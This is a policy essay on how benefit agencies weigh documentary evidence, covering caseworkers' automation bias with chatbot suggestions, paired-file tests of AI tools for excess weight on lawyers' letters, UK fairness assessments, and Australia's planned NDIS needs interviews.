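When a tool suggests an answer, a caseworker can make two mistakes: accepting a wrong suggestion or rejecting a right one. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Its participants were 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules for SNAP, the main US food benefit. Of the 125, 31 worked alone and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question.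 The researchers wrote the suggestions into the test in advance to control how many were right, from 53% for some caseworkers to 100% for others.

The table shows how often caseworkers answered correctly on the 35 questions for which the researchers had prepared both right and wrong suggestions.

| Questions | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 75% | 85% |
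| Medium | 22% | 54% | 79% |
| Hard | 13% | 22% | 68% |
| All 35 | 19% | 38% | 73% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone, though there were only four such questions. On hard questions, caseworkers answered wrongly about a third of the time even when shown the right answer. They could not tell how accurate their chatbot was, since their estimates had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04).

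The suggestions still helped overall. Caseworkers who saw them scored 70% on the full test, while those who didn't scored 49%. An authority could reasonably want its staff to have such a tool, but it should not expect them to catch most of the tool's errors.

Nor would their review make up for a tool that works better on well-documented claims. Suppose its suggestions are right for 95% of claims with full files and 70% of claims with thin ones. If caseworkers responded to them as they did on the 35 questions, the share of correct decisions would be:

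full files: 0.95 × 73% + 0.05 × 19% = 70%

thin files: 0.70 × 73% + 0.30 × 19% = 57%

The gap falls from 25 percentage points to 13 only because caseworkers reject many correct suggestions, and reject more of them on the full files. Both groups would get worse decisions than if the caseworkers had followed the tool. This calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't predict its size, because real claims are not multiple-choice questions and caseworkers who know their own benefit well may do better.

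Other studies are more encouraging about human review. *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found no sign of automation bias (relying too heavily on automated advice) in experiments that included 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They took part shortly after a national scandal over a childcare benefits algorithm, which may have made them unusually wary. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did realistic work than when online workers judged unfamiliar cases. In child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which workers and an algorithm together made better and more equitable decisions than either would have made alone.

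The Colorado adjudicators also reviewed the AI drafts carefully. They sent a draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded one entirely. Editing used up the time the tool had saved, but it was worthwhile because quality reviewers preferred the edited versions to the raw ones.

How well people review a tool's work seems to depend partly on how much effort it takes to disagree. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort. Benefits offices can create the same problem through their procedures. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a member of a civil society group worried that caseworkers using a benefits tool called Avola might have to write a report justifying any departure from its recommendation. Having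 to write one would give busy caseworkers a reason unrelated to the claimant to accept the recommendation.

Whether the tool is too harsh or too lenient may matter too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts corrected deliberately wrong scores on student work. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if the score was labelled as AI's than if it was labelled as a person's. If caseworkers behave similarly, they may do less to correct an AI tool that is too harsh on people without documents than to correct a colleague who makes the same mistake.

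Staff may also pay attention to only some scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but noticed extreme ones. A cautious model should give someone with few records a score near the average, so caseworkers would probably ignore it and use their own judgement. That would protect the person from a poor estimate but leave them subject to the caseworker's existing assumptions about what a lack of records means.

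Human review is therefore a partial safeguard that works better for some errors than others. An adjudicator in Colorado could see a badly worded question on the screen and rewrite it, but a caseworker has to go back to the original to see what a summary has left out. If Denise's case manager reads her questionnaire first, a summary that omits her trouble with dressing will look wrong, but a manager who is short of time and starts with the summary will see no sign in it that anything is missing.

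## Testing a tool for excess weight on documents

A caseworker who sees only one version of Denise's file cannot know how the tool would have treated another. The agency can find out with a paired-file test, in which it gives the tool two versions of the same case that differ in one feature and compares the decisions.

### Four versions of one claim

Suppose the agency starts with Denise's questionnaire and two facts staff have already verified: her diagnosis and the date she stopped work. Her condition and her own account stay the same in every version.

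| Version | What the agency adds | What a sound tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | Nothing | Provide the baseline |
| Lawyer's covering letter | A restatement of the two verified facts | Make the same decision |
| Independent confirmation | A statement from an occupational therapist who has watched Denise dress and confirms her account | Approve somewhat more often |
| New evidence | A letter recording that she has twice dropped a boiling pan | Approve more often if the fact bears on the criteria |

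Only the covering letter isolates the effect of status, because it gives the tool no new information. If adding it consistently changes decisions, the tool is giving it excess weight. The letter must not repeat Denise's account of dressing, which nobody has verified, because the lawyer might then seem to be vouching for it.

The therapist's statement is evidence, even though Denise had already described the same difficulties. Ineligible people would get such a statement less often than eligible people, so its likelihood ratio is above 1 and some rise in approvals is correct. The new evidence helps catch the opposite fault, because a tool that ignored every letter would pass the status test but would be useless to a claimant with something to prove.

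A covering letter also makes the file longer and repeats part of it, so if approvals rise, the agency can add a version in which Denise signs the same text herself. If the rise disappears without the law firm's name, the name caused it; if it remains, the repetition or wording did.

The US disability study gave little support to the idea that having a lawyer is itself evidence of eligibility, though a supplier might raise this as an objection. An agency that wants to count a lawyer's name should first show from its own cases that the name predicts eligibility.

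### Counting the decisions that change

Suppose the agency runs 400 claims with and without the covering letter.

| | Approved with letter | Refused with letter |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without letter | 160 | 20 |
| Refused without letter | 60 | 160 |

The letter turns 60 refusals into approvals and 20 approvals into refusals, so the approval rate rises from 45% to 55%.

net effect = (60 − 20) / 400 = 10 percentage points

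standard error = √(60 + 20 − 40²/400) / 400 = 2.2 percentage points

The 95% interval is therefore about 6 to 14 points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether chance could explain the difference. It uses only the 80 pairs in which the decision changed. If the letter had no effect, about 40 should have changed in each direction.

McNemar's statistic = (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 1,600 / 80 = 20

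Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 20 or more about eight times in a million.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise because it compares each claim with itself. If the agency had used 400 claims with letters and 400 different claims without them, the same approval rates would have given an interval of about 3 to 17 points.

Some decisions would have changed without the letter, because many language models give different answers to the same input. To measure this, the agency can run the plain file twice. If 40 of the 400 decisions differ, 20 in each direction, the 20 approvals that became refusals in the main test are not evidence that the letter harmed anyone.

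Running every version ten times gives a better estimate for each claim, but the agency has still tested only 400 claims. Treating the results as 4,000 separate pairs would shrink the interval to about a third of its width and overstate the precision. The agency should average the runs for each claim, then calculate the uncertainty from the differences between claims.

### Order, gaps and combinations

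A letter at the front of the file pushes everything else back, and some models use information in the middle of a long text less well. The agency can put the letter first in half the runs and last in the other half. It can also add a neutral page of the same length to the plain file, so that the other documents stay in the same positions.

How the file presents a gap may matter too. A file can lack a medical report, or it can contain the line "no medical evidence supplied". The agency should test both, because a study of medical diagnosis suggests that models can misuse statements about what is absent. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, split patients' details into separate findings and showed five small models different combinations of them. Five medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest effects without knowing which model had produced them.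 They found 111 valid, eight questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 came from a group of effects that the researchers had already marked as possible misuse of absent findings. In some cases, a note that the patient had not travelled recently made a model favour a diagnosis of asthma attack.

Many effects in the review that looked strange were medically reasonable, so an agency should not assume that an odd result is an error. Experienced caseworkers would need to make the same kind of judgement about benefits files.

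Liao and colleagues also found that testing one finding at a time missed much of what happened when findings appeared together, detecting none of the 11 invalid effects. Testing pairs detected four. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had drawn all 11 from an analysis of up to three findings at once. But a lawyer's letter could plausibly make a large difference to a thin file and none to a full one, so the agency should test it with both.

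### Varying many features at once

An agency that wants to test how much weight a tool gives to letters, payslips, diagnoses and a charity's support could test each separately or vary them all together. *Digital Gatekeepers* applies the second method to simulated immigration decisions. The researchers generated 10,000 pairs of applicants and gave each applicant random values for nine features, including education, job plans and previous trips to the United States. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose which applicant in each pair to admit. The researchers compared the results with an earlier experiment in which people made the same kind of choice.

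Because the features vary independently, a statistical model can estimate a weight for each one. An applicant's score is the sum of their weights, and the model converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

GPT-4 gave a contract with a US employer a weight 4.39 higher than it gave a plan to look for work after arriving. By this formula, if two applicants differed only in this respect, it would choose the one with the contract about 99% of the time. GPT-3.5 would do so 91% of the time and people 65%.

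The contract is the feature closest to institutional backing, but the preference for it does not necessarily show excess weight. Someone with a job waiting is more likely to be able to support themselves, and the experiment had no right answers to judge the size of the preference against.

The study also shows why an agency cannot test a tool for fairness just by asking it. In an interview, GPT-3.5's answer was that gender should not influence immigration decisions. But the weights estimated in the experiment imply that it would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man 58% of the time.

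For benefits, the agency should have the tool decide each file separately, since one claimant's award does not normally depend on another's. To test six features with paired tests that share the same 400 plain files, the agency needs 2,800 runs and can measure each effect to within about four points. If it instead varied all six features at random across 2,800 different files, the precision would be about the same, and it could also look for combinations, such as a letter that matters only when there are no payslips. *Digital Gatekeepers* estimated only the average effect of each feature, so it could have missed such combinations.

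Random variation can produce files that make little sense, such as a specialist's report for someone with no diagnosis. It can also produce uninformative pairs. The immigration researchers found many in which one applicant was better on every feature or the two were nearly the same. The paired-file test is easier to explain to a claimant or a court, so an agency might use random variation to look for problems and paired files to confirm them.

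### Testing the tool with its staff

If caseworkers make the final decision, the agency also needs to know whether they reduce the tool's preference for documents or add to it. A caseworker who saw the same claim with and without a covering letter would recognise it, so different caseworkers have to decide the two versions. Adding a covering letter to half the files in a trial like the one in Colorado would create four groups: letter and tool, letter only, tool only, and neither.

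Suppose the letter raises approvals by six percentage points when caseworkers work alone and by ten when they use the tool. The tool has then added four points to a preference that staff already had. An agency that tested only the software would attribute all ten points to it.

This test needs many more decisions. With 400 different claims in each group and about half of them approved, the four-point estimate would have a margin of error of about ten points. Reducing the margin to four points would take roughly 2,400 claims in each group, or 9,600 in all. Giving the same claims to all four groups would lower that number somewhat.

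### Why paired files cannot reveal unequal access

A tool could make identical decisions with and without the covering letter and still refuse most eligible people in group B of the worked example, because the test supplies a letter for every claimant and many real claimants could not get one. To measure the effect of unequal access, an agency needs to compare the rate of false denials among eligible people who have documents with the rate among those who don't, so it must find out how many of the people it refused were eligible.

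An agency can test whether a tool gives documents too much weight by investigating a random sample of refusals. The US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes a programme that has investigated samples of unemployment insurance denials since August 2001. States were still drawing samples for 2025, under the Department's guidelines. Each state samples at least 150 denials a year for each of three types of reason: insufficient past earnings, the way the last job ended, and other conditions, such as looking for work. Investigators collect new information from claimants, employers and others, then decide whether the stated reason for the denial was right.

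*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of all denials over the previous ten years were improper, including some that the state or an appeal had already corrected. In 2023, 11% of denials for insufficient earnings were improper nationally, compared with 35% in Georgia. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in Georgia's earnings denials. Wages can be missing from the records if an employer underreports them or wrongly treats a worker as an independent contractor. Georgia's 35% figure comes from 146 cases, so it could easily be eight points too high or too low.

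The programme may underestimate the problem for people with few records. In the 2024 results, investigators did not interview the claimant in 56% of earnings cases and 50% of cases about how a job ended. If an employer paid cash and kept no record, an investigator who never spoke to the worker could wrongly conclude that the denial was correct. The department's data forms for these cases have fields for sex, ethnicity and education but not for whether the claimant had a representative or had sent documents. Adding those two fields would let states measure documentation privilege with a system they already run.

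The share of refusals that are wrong differs from the share of eligible people who are refused. In an invented example, an agency decides 10,000 claims and investigates 300 refusals from each group. It also checks a sample of approvals and finds 90% correct in both groups.

| | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Eligible people approved | 4,500 | 900 |
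| Refusals | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of refusals found to be wrong | 10% | 20% |
| Eligible people refused | 100 | 600 |
| False-denial rate | 100 / 4,600 = 2% | 600 / 1,500 = 40% |

Refusals of people without documents are only twice as likely to be wrong as refusals of people with documents, but an eligible person without documents is about 18 times as likely to be refused as one with them. Sampling error is small compared with this gap, since the 40% could reasonably be anywhere from 34% to 45%.

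The gap reflects both excess weight on documents and unequal access to them. If the paired-file test shows that covering letters have little effect, the agency should suspect that people are being refused because they cannot get real evidence. Investigators must establish eligibility in some other way, such as an interview or a medical assessment that the agency pays for, because asking for the missing document again would repeat the original mistake. Even a good sample of refusals leaves out people who gave up before a decision.

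### What DWP published about its advances model

*UC Advances Model*, DWP's July 2025 fairness assessment, covers requests for Universal Credit advances made between April 2024 and March 2025. DWP calculated how often its fraud model flagged requests from different groups and how often staff then refused the flagged requests. The table shows each group's rate divided by the comparison group's, so 1 means no difference.

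| Group | Comparison group | Flagged by the model | Refused after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
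| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 is for an unusual group that makes up only 0.1% of the data. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are more worrying. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but staff refused a much smaller share of the older group's flagged requests. DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

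The department considered a result good if both ratios were above 1 or both were below it. The model's result for couples met this standard. But staff refused flagged couples only about a quarter as often as flagged single people, so a flag on a couple was more likely to be a false alarm. That suggests the model flagged couples too readily, even though it flagged them less often overall.

DWP did not test whether documents or representation affected the results. Its second measure could hide such an effect, because it counts a flag as correct whenever staff refuse the advance. If staff refused an honest claimant because she could not prove her rent, her case would count as fraud that the model had caught.

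Flags also affect who has to provide evidence. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, analysed 51 freedom of information requests to DWP and found that staff who receive a flagged payment request decide whether to pay it or ask for more information. Groups that the model flags more often are therefore likely to be asked for more information more often. DWP defends the model by pointing out that demanding evidence from everybody would add steps for all legitimate claimants.

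DWP could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. Having a lawyer is not a protected characteristic, which may be why the assessment left it out. But it should be easier to study than ethnicity, since staff can record whether a claimant sent documents or had a representative without asking personal questions.

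The IMA, which monitors how UK public bodies treat the rights of EU citizens after Brexit, closed an inquiry into the model in August 2026. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA reports that classified information from DWP assured it that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. That rules out the most direct form of discrimination, but a model can still treat groups differently by using other details that are more common in one group. Similarly, a model could favour people with documents even if none of its inputs recorded whether they had them, and only a comparison of its results for people with and without documents would reveal this.

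### What Scotland published about its document reader

Social Security Scotland uses a simpler tool, Document Understanding, for its adult and child disability benefits. It copies information from PDF application forms using optical character recognition, which converts images of text into data.

In August 2025, a member of the public asked Social Security Scotland for any assessments of the tool's fairness. The agency replied in *Bias and fairness assessments regarding the AI Document Understanding system* (2025) that it had no fairness or algorithmic impact assessment and did not need one, because the public does not use the tool directly and the tool's training did not involve personally identifiable information. Staff had considered an equality impact assessment and signed a declaration that the tool did not require one.

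Social Security Scotland did not set formal targets or benchmarks for the tool, according to its *Reports and assessments relating to AI Document Understanding* (2025). Its *Issues relating to AI Document Understanding and Client Advisor Knowledge Assist systems* (2025) lists 80 cases in which the tool had trouble extracting information from a form and three in which it could not read the file. The agency had logged no incidents and identified no complaints. The reply does not include the number of forms the tool processed, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate.

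Copying a form is much less risky than deciding a claim, so a full impact assessment may well have been unnecessary. But software can misread some people's forms more often than others', whatever its training data. If the tool handles handwriting, a typed form from an advice centre would probably be easier for it to read than one Denise filled in with swollen fingers. The agency did not test whether documentation or representation affected the results, but it could begin by checking how many of the 80 problem forms were handwritten and how many applicants had help.

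### Cost, privacy and gaming

The software part of a paired-file test is cheap. Testing four versions of 400 claims ten times each takes 16,000 runs, which a computer can do without caseworkers. Preparing the files takes longer, and investigating refusals costs the most because staff have to contact people. Even so, the US programme sampled about 24,000 denials for its 2024 results.

An agency can share invented claims with outside researchers without compromising privacy, but these claims tend to be too tidy. Real files contain contradictions, illegible pages and letters about the wrong condition, and a tool may rely more on a lawyer's summary when the rest of the file is confusing. Closed claims are more realistic, but they contain medical histories, so the agency should remove names and run them only on secure systems. It also has to remove traces of a real lawyer, such as a questionnaire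 that refers to "my client".

The result also depends on which claims the agency tests. A covering letter is unlikely to change the decision on a very strong or very weak claim, so testing only borderline claims would exaggerate the letter's effect on the whole caseload. A random sample gives the overall effect, and the agency can report extra borderline claims separately.

Agencies often worry that publishing details of a tool will help people cheat. Of the 51 requests that Currie and Spring examined, DWP fully answered seven and partly answered 24. When it withheld information, it most often cited an exemption for law enforcement, out of concern that fraudsters would use the details to evade its checks. That is a good reason to keep some of a fraud model's inputs secret, but a poor reason to withhold the result of a covering-letter test. If the letter has no effect, fraudsters learn nothing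 useful. If it has an effect, the agency needs to fix the tool anyway, and could delay publication until it has done so.

Suppliers can also game the test. A supplier that had seen the test files could train its tool to ignore the letters in them without changing how it treats other letters. The agency should therefore keep some files secret, replace them regularly and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

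## Changing who must supply the evidence

An agency that wrongly refuses many people who lack documents cannot solve the problem just by adjusting its software, because it still knows too little about them. It has to get the evidence another way. It could interview applicants, collect records or pay for examinations itself, accept signed statements, or fund advisers to help. Australia is planning to interview applicants on a very large scale.

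### Australia's planned interview

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as personal care, therapy and equipment for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). Many of them use reports from doctors and therapists to show what they need, and these reports can be expensive. In *I thought getting my child a diagnosis would be the hardest part*, Gilpin (2026), a parent, describes waiting lists, assessments, reports and "thousands of dollars" before the family had started with the NDIS.

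The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, plans to rely mainly on an interview instead. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, describes the process. A trained NDIA employee interviews the participant using a modified version of I-CAN, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs. The questions cover 12 areas of life, and the assessor records how often the person needs support and how much. One item is dressing, so an Australian in Denise's position could describe her mornings to the person writing the report. A second questionnaire covers her circumstances, such as where she lives and what help her family gives.

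The NDIA then converts the report into a budget using a method set out in legal rules. The method varies with the type of support. The budget for personal care depends on the estimated hours of help and their cost, a manual wheelchair may have a set price, and complex home modifications need quotes.

The department has not finished the calculations, but an invented example shows how much one answer could matter. Suppose help with dressing takes half an hour and costs A$70 an hour.

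every day: 365 × 0.5 × A$70 = A$12,775 a year

three days a week: 156 × 0.5 × A$70 = A$5,460 a year

If a woman who needs help every day is interviewed during a good week and understates her needs, she could lose more than A$7,000 a year. The interview doesn't rely on official letters, but her budget still depends on how well she describes her needs and how well the assessor questions her. She can bring an advocate, who might notice the mistake.

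The NDIA planned to start in mid-2026, but after a consultation the government moved the date to 1 April 2027, according to the department's *NDIS Rules* (2026). The change will begin with adults, and the department expects to complete it for all participants by December 2030. As of December 2026, the old system still applies.

| | Current plans | Plans under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence of need | Information from the participant, often including professionals' reports | A structured interview, with reports for some supports |
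| How staff set the budget | They decide which individual supports are reasonable and necessary | They apply a budget method to the assessment report |
| What a review examines | Individual supports | Whether the assessment was accurate and staff applied the method correctly |

### Where professionals' reports will still matter

The NDIA justifies the change in its *New way of planning* by saying that getting evidence is "frustrating, time-consuming and expensive". It says participants could instead spend their funding on support rather than reports, and therapists could spend more time treating people.

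Under the August proposals, this would be true only for some supports. There are 23 detailed assessments for needs such as epilepsy care, wheelchairs and home modifications. For most of these, the assessor will look for a health professional's report before deciding whether the assessment is necessary. Someone who needs their home or vehicle adapted would still need an occupational therapist's report. A woman with no therapist might get paid help with dressing but struggle to get an accessible bathroom. The interview would reduce unequal access to evidence much more for everyday care than for specialised equipment.

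The consultation paper gives professionals' reports no set role in the main interview. Respondents to the earlier consultation asked how the NDIA would resolve a conflict between a clinician's advice and the assessment. The department recorded the question in July without answering it. Until the final rules appear, it is unclear how closely an assessor must consider a report that a participant brings.

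The rules for joining the scheme are changing too. The Justice and Equity Centre's *NDIS ‘Future Generations’ Bill* (2026) explains that applicants can currently use reports from their own doctors and therapists. From 1 January 2028, access will depend on a standardised assessment of what a person can do, according to the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). The government also intends to stop using lists of diagnoses that make it easier to qualify, which should reduce the advantage of having the right diagnosis documented.

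But the new law also restricts eligibility to people who have had all appropriate treatment for their impairment. An interview can show that someone cannot dress themselves, but it is a poor way to show that no treatment would help. Applicants will probably still need medical records for that, and someone who has never been able to see a specialist may have neither the treatment nor the records.

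### Who can change the budget

An NDIA official will approve every plan, but the NDIA's *a new way of planning* explains that the law requires the budget to follow from the assessment report and the method in the rules. An official who thinks the budget is too low for an unusual case therefore seems to have little room to add money without changing the assessment.

Participants who disagree with a decision will still be able to ask the NDIA for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The tribunal can currently confirm, vary or replace a decision, according to Family Advocacy's *NDIS guide to the ART* (2025). It will still stand in the original decision maker's place, but it will also have to apply the budget rules. According to the department's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026), it will mainly consider whether the assessment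 captured the person's needs and whether the official applied the method correctly. If the assessment was wrong, the tribunal can arrange a full or partial reassessment, which may raise the budget, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The Department of Social Services (2024), which was then responsible for the scheme, said that all aspects of a decision to approve a participant's supports would be reviewable under both systems. Even so, participants could still have a weaker appeal. Suppose the assessor correctly records that a man needs two hours of help a day, but the method allows too little money for someone who lives as he does. The tribunal could check the arithmetic, but it apparently could not replace the resulting budget with one it considered reasonable.

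A therapist's report would still be useful on appeal, as evidence that the interview had missed something. Some of the advantage of being able to pay for a report may therefore move from the application to the appeal.

The 2026 law, which came into force in stages from August, also lets the NDIA automate some administrative work. In July, the department reported that some respondents to the consultation that closed in March had worried that automation would reduce or replace human decision-making. The government describes a narrower power, for tasks such as processing claims and payments. The department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) explains that the NDIA must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. An independent review in 2029 must examine the law's effects, including its effect on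 appeals, but many participants will already have budgets under the new method by then.

### What the government and its critics say

The government's strongest argument is that the current system is unfair. It has no standard way to collect information about what participants need, so similar people can get different plans, and disputes go to the tribunal. A free interview would help people who cannot afford reports or who live far from specialists.

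There is less evidence on how much reports or income affect the size of a plan. When the government proposed a similar change in 2020 and 2021, it pointed to larger average plans in wealthier areas. This is consistent with money buying better evidence, but area averages cannot prove it, because people in those areas may also have different disabilities, more therapists nearby or more experience of dealing with officials. A better test would compare people with the same needs, with and without private reports. The department's 2026 consultation papers include no such comparison.

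The government also wants to save money. According to the Parliamentary Library, the government projected in its 2026–27 budget that the reforms would reduce spending growth by A$37.8 billion over four years, and its initial modelling put the number of participants at about 600,000 by the end of the decade. Those figures cover the whole package, so they don't show that the interview will reduce participants' budgets. But they give participants good reason to want to see the budget method before it applies to them.

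The consultation that closed in March 2026 drew 1,518 responses, and many respondents wanted to know how scores would determine funding. Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, objected that nobody had tested the assessment for validity, accessibility or cultural safety with autistic people. Other respondents worried that assessors without clinical training would miss complex or fluctuating conditions, and that some people would hide their difficulties out of habit. OTSi (2026), an occupational therapists' group, objected to centring funding decisions on a standardised tool rather than on a judgement about which supports are reasonable and necessary. It wanted the government to delay the change until after publishing the full draft rules.

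The two sides also disagree about whether the tool works. The department describes its approach as "independently validated". Weisenberger (2026) reports in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* that the planned tool has been neither properly validated nor independently reviewed, citing an anonymous tip and an independent researcher's submission to the Senate. They may partly be describing different versions of the tool. The original I-CAN has been in use for over 20 years, but the NDIA is modifying it and adding a budget method. Good results for the original questionnaire would not show that the new version gives people enough money.

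Georgia van Toorn, an NDIS expert quoted by the Parliamentary Library, welcomed needs-based assessment but argued that any algorithm used must be open to scrutiny, including its classification rules and training data. From what the department has published, the budget method looks like a set of fixed rules rather than a language model. That should make it easier to check once the rules are public.

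#### The plan that failed in 2021

The government had announced a similar system, called independent assessments, in 2020. Health professionals working for contractors would have used standard questionnaires to assess people they had never met. The assessments would have been free, and the NDIA would have used them to decide who could join the NDIS and how much funding participants received.

Disability organisations objected that a stranger could not understand a complicated life in a few hours. Bruce Bonyhady, the NDIA's first chair, called the plan "robo-planning". The federal minister, Linda Reynolds, abandoned it in July 2021 after state and territory ministers refused to support it. Because the plan never went ahead, there is little evidence of how it would have affected people's budgets.

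Bonyhady later co-chaired the 2023 review that recommended the new needs assessments, so he evidently saw a difference between these and the earlier assessments. The new assessors will work for the NDIA instead of a contractor, the questions focus on the support people need, and participants can ask for a replacement assessment. But some respondents in 2026 doubted that NDIA employees would be impartial. The main objections from 2021, to strangers assessing participants and formulas setting their budgets, could easily apply again if the interviews are rushed or the method for setting budgets stays unclear.

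### The agency collects the evidence

An agency can also keep using medical evidence but collect it itself. In the United States, the Social Security Administration must make every reasonable effort to obtain a disability claimant's medical records, generally for at least the previous 12 months. If the records are not enough, it can pay for an examination. The Department of Veterans Affairs has a similar duty to help veterans with their claims.

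This reduces unequal access, because an applicant no longer needs money or persistence to get a report. It can also make a gap in the file easier to interpret. If the agency asked the hospital itself and found no record of Denise, she was probably never a patient there and is not hiding a bad report.

The cost of an examination can be modest compared with the benefit at stake. In group B of the worked example, 750 people had no letter. Suppose the agency pays £200 to examine each of them, and the examination is as accurate as the interview in that example, which identified 240 of the 300 eligible people.

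750 × £200 / 240 = £625 for each eligible person approved

That is an eighth of the £5,000 a year the benefit is worth in the example. But the agency would also approve 90 ineligible people, and 60 eligible people would still not get the benefit.

Paid examinations, which PIP already uses, introduce errors of their own. For *PIP and ESA assessments* (2018), the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee heard from thousands of claimants, many of whom described errors in the assessors' reports. One report said that a claimant walked her dog every day, when she could barely walk and had no dog. People with complaints were more likely to write in, so these accounts can't be used to estimate an error rate. The committee recommended recording assessments by default, which would let claimants prove what they had said.

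The US Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general found in *Contract Medical Exam Program Limitations Put Veterans at Risk for Inaccurate Claims Decisions* (2022) that contractors' examinations had not consistently met the required accuracy rate of 92%. Even at that rate, about one examination in 12 would contain errors, though many errors would not change the decision.

An agency's own report can also carry too much weight. If a caseworker believes a contractor who met Denise once over a neighbour who helps her every morning, the caseworker is still favouring official documents, even though the agency now supplies them. The agency should therefore include its own reports in the paired-file test. It could put the same observations in a contractor's report and in a letter from the claimant's doctor and see whether the decision changes.

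### A signed statement, checked later

For some facts, an agency may not need documents before it pays. It can accept the applicant's signed statement and investigate a sample afterwards. In the US school meals programme, families usually state their income on a form, and districts normally ask only about 3% of them for proof.

John Burghardt and colleagues' *Evaluation of the National School Lunch Program Application/Verification Pilot Projects* (2004) compared districts that required proof of income with every application with similar districts that did not. Requiring proof did not detectably reduce the share of approved families who were ineligible, possibly because a payslip proves one person's wage but cannot prove that nobody else in the household is earning. It did reduce the share of eligible families who got the benefit. The districts were not chosen at random and the study is old,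 but it is unusually relevant because it measured both accuracy and take-up.

Requiring less evidence from applicants can also make fraud easier. During the pandemic, the US government created an unemployment benefit for self-employed people and others outside the normal system, and at first let them certify their own eligibility without proving their past work. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud across all unemployment programmes, including this one, came to between $100 billion and $135 billion during the pandemic. Much of the fraud involved stolen identities, so checking applicants' identities could have prevented much of it without asking honest cleaners for payslips they never had.

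Checking a small sample is a good way to measure false statements but a weak way to deter them. Suppose a false claim is worth £5,000 and the agency checks 5% of claims. If it always catches a false one and recovers the money, the expected gain from cheating is

0.95 × £5,000 − 0.05 × penalty

The penalty would have to reach £95,000 to cancel out the gain from lying. Most people do not calculate like this, and many would not lie whatever the gain. But an agency that relies on signed statements for large payments needs some other protection, such as an identity check or more frequent checks on the largest claims.

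Harsh penalties can also frighten honest people who are unsure of the rules. Under Australia's 2026 law, giving the NDIA false or misleading information can carry up to 12 months in prison. Someone whose condition changes from week to week may worry that an honest description of a bad week will look false once they improve.

A signed statement removes the problem of unequal access to documents at the time of the decision, and leaves no letter for a caseworker or a tool to overvalue. But the later check can bring both problems back. If the agency then demands documents the applicant never had, it has only postponed the refusal, and may also demand repayment. In the school meals survey, most of the families who lost their benefit after failing to respond were eligible. An agency should let people in the sample prove their case in other ways, such as an interview or a call to someone who knows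 them. There is a small precedent in the NDIS, where participants will have to keep records of their spending for three years but can offer other evidence that they received a service if they have not kept a record in the required format.

This approach suits facts that applicants know well, such as their rent or how often they need help. It is less suitable for establishing a diagnosis or whether a treatment would work.

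### Paying for advisers

The remaining option is to keep requiring evidence but fund people to help applicants provide it. The best evidence that help raises take-up comes from a randomised trial in Pennsylvania, reported in Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo's *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019). The trial covered about 30,000 people aged 60 or over who were probably eligible for food benefits but did not receive them. One group got a letter saying they were probably eligible, another got the letter and an offer of help with the application, including the documents, and the rest got neither.

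| Group | Enrolled within nine months |
|---|---|
| No contact | 6% |
| Information only | 11% |
| Information and help | 18% |

Help therefore added about seven percentage points to the effect of information alone. It cost only about $60 for each additional person enrolled. But the people who enrolled because of the letter or the help were, on average, less poor and less ill than those who enrolled on their own. They were still entitled to the money, but the finding suggests that an offer by post and telephone may miss the people who most need it.

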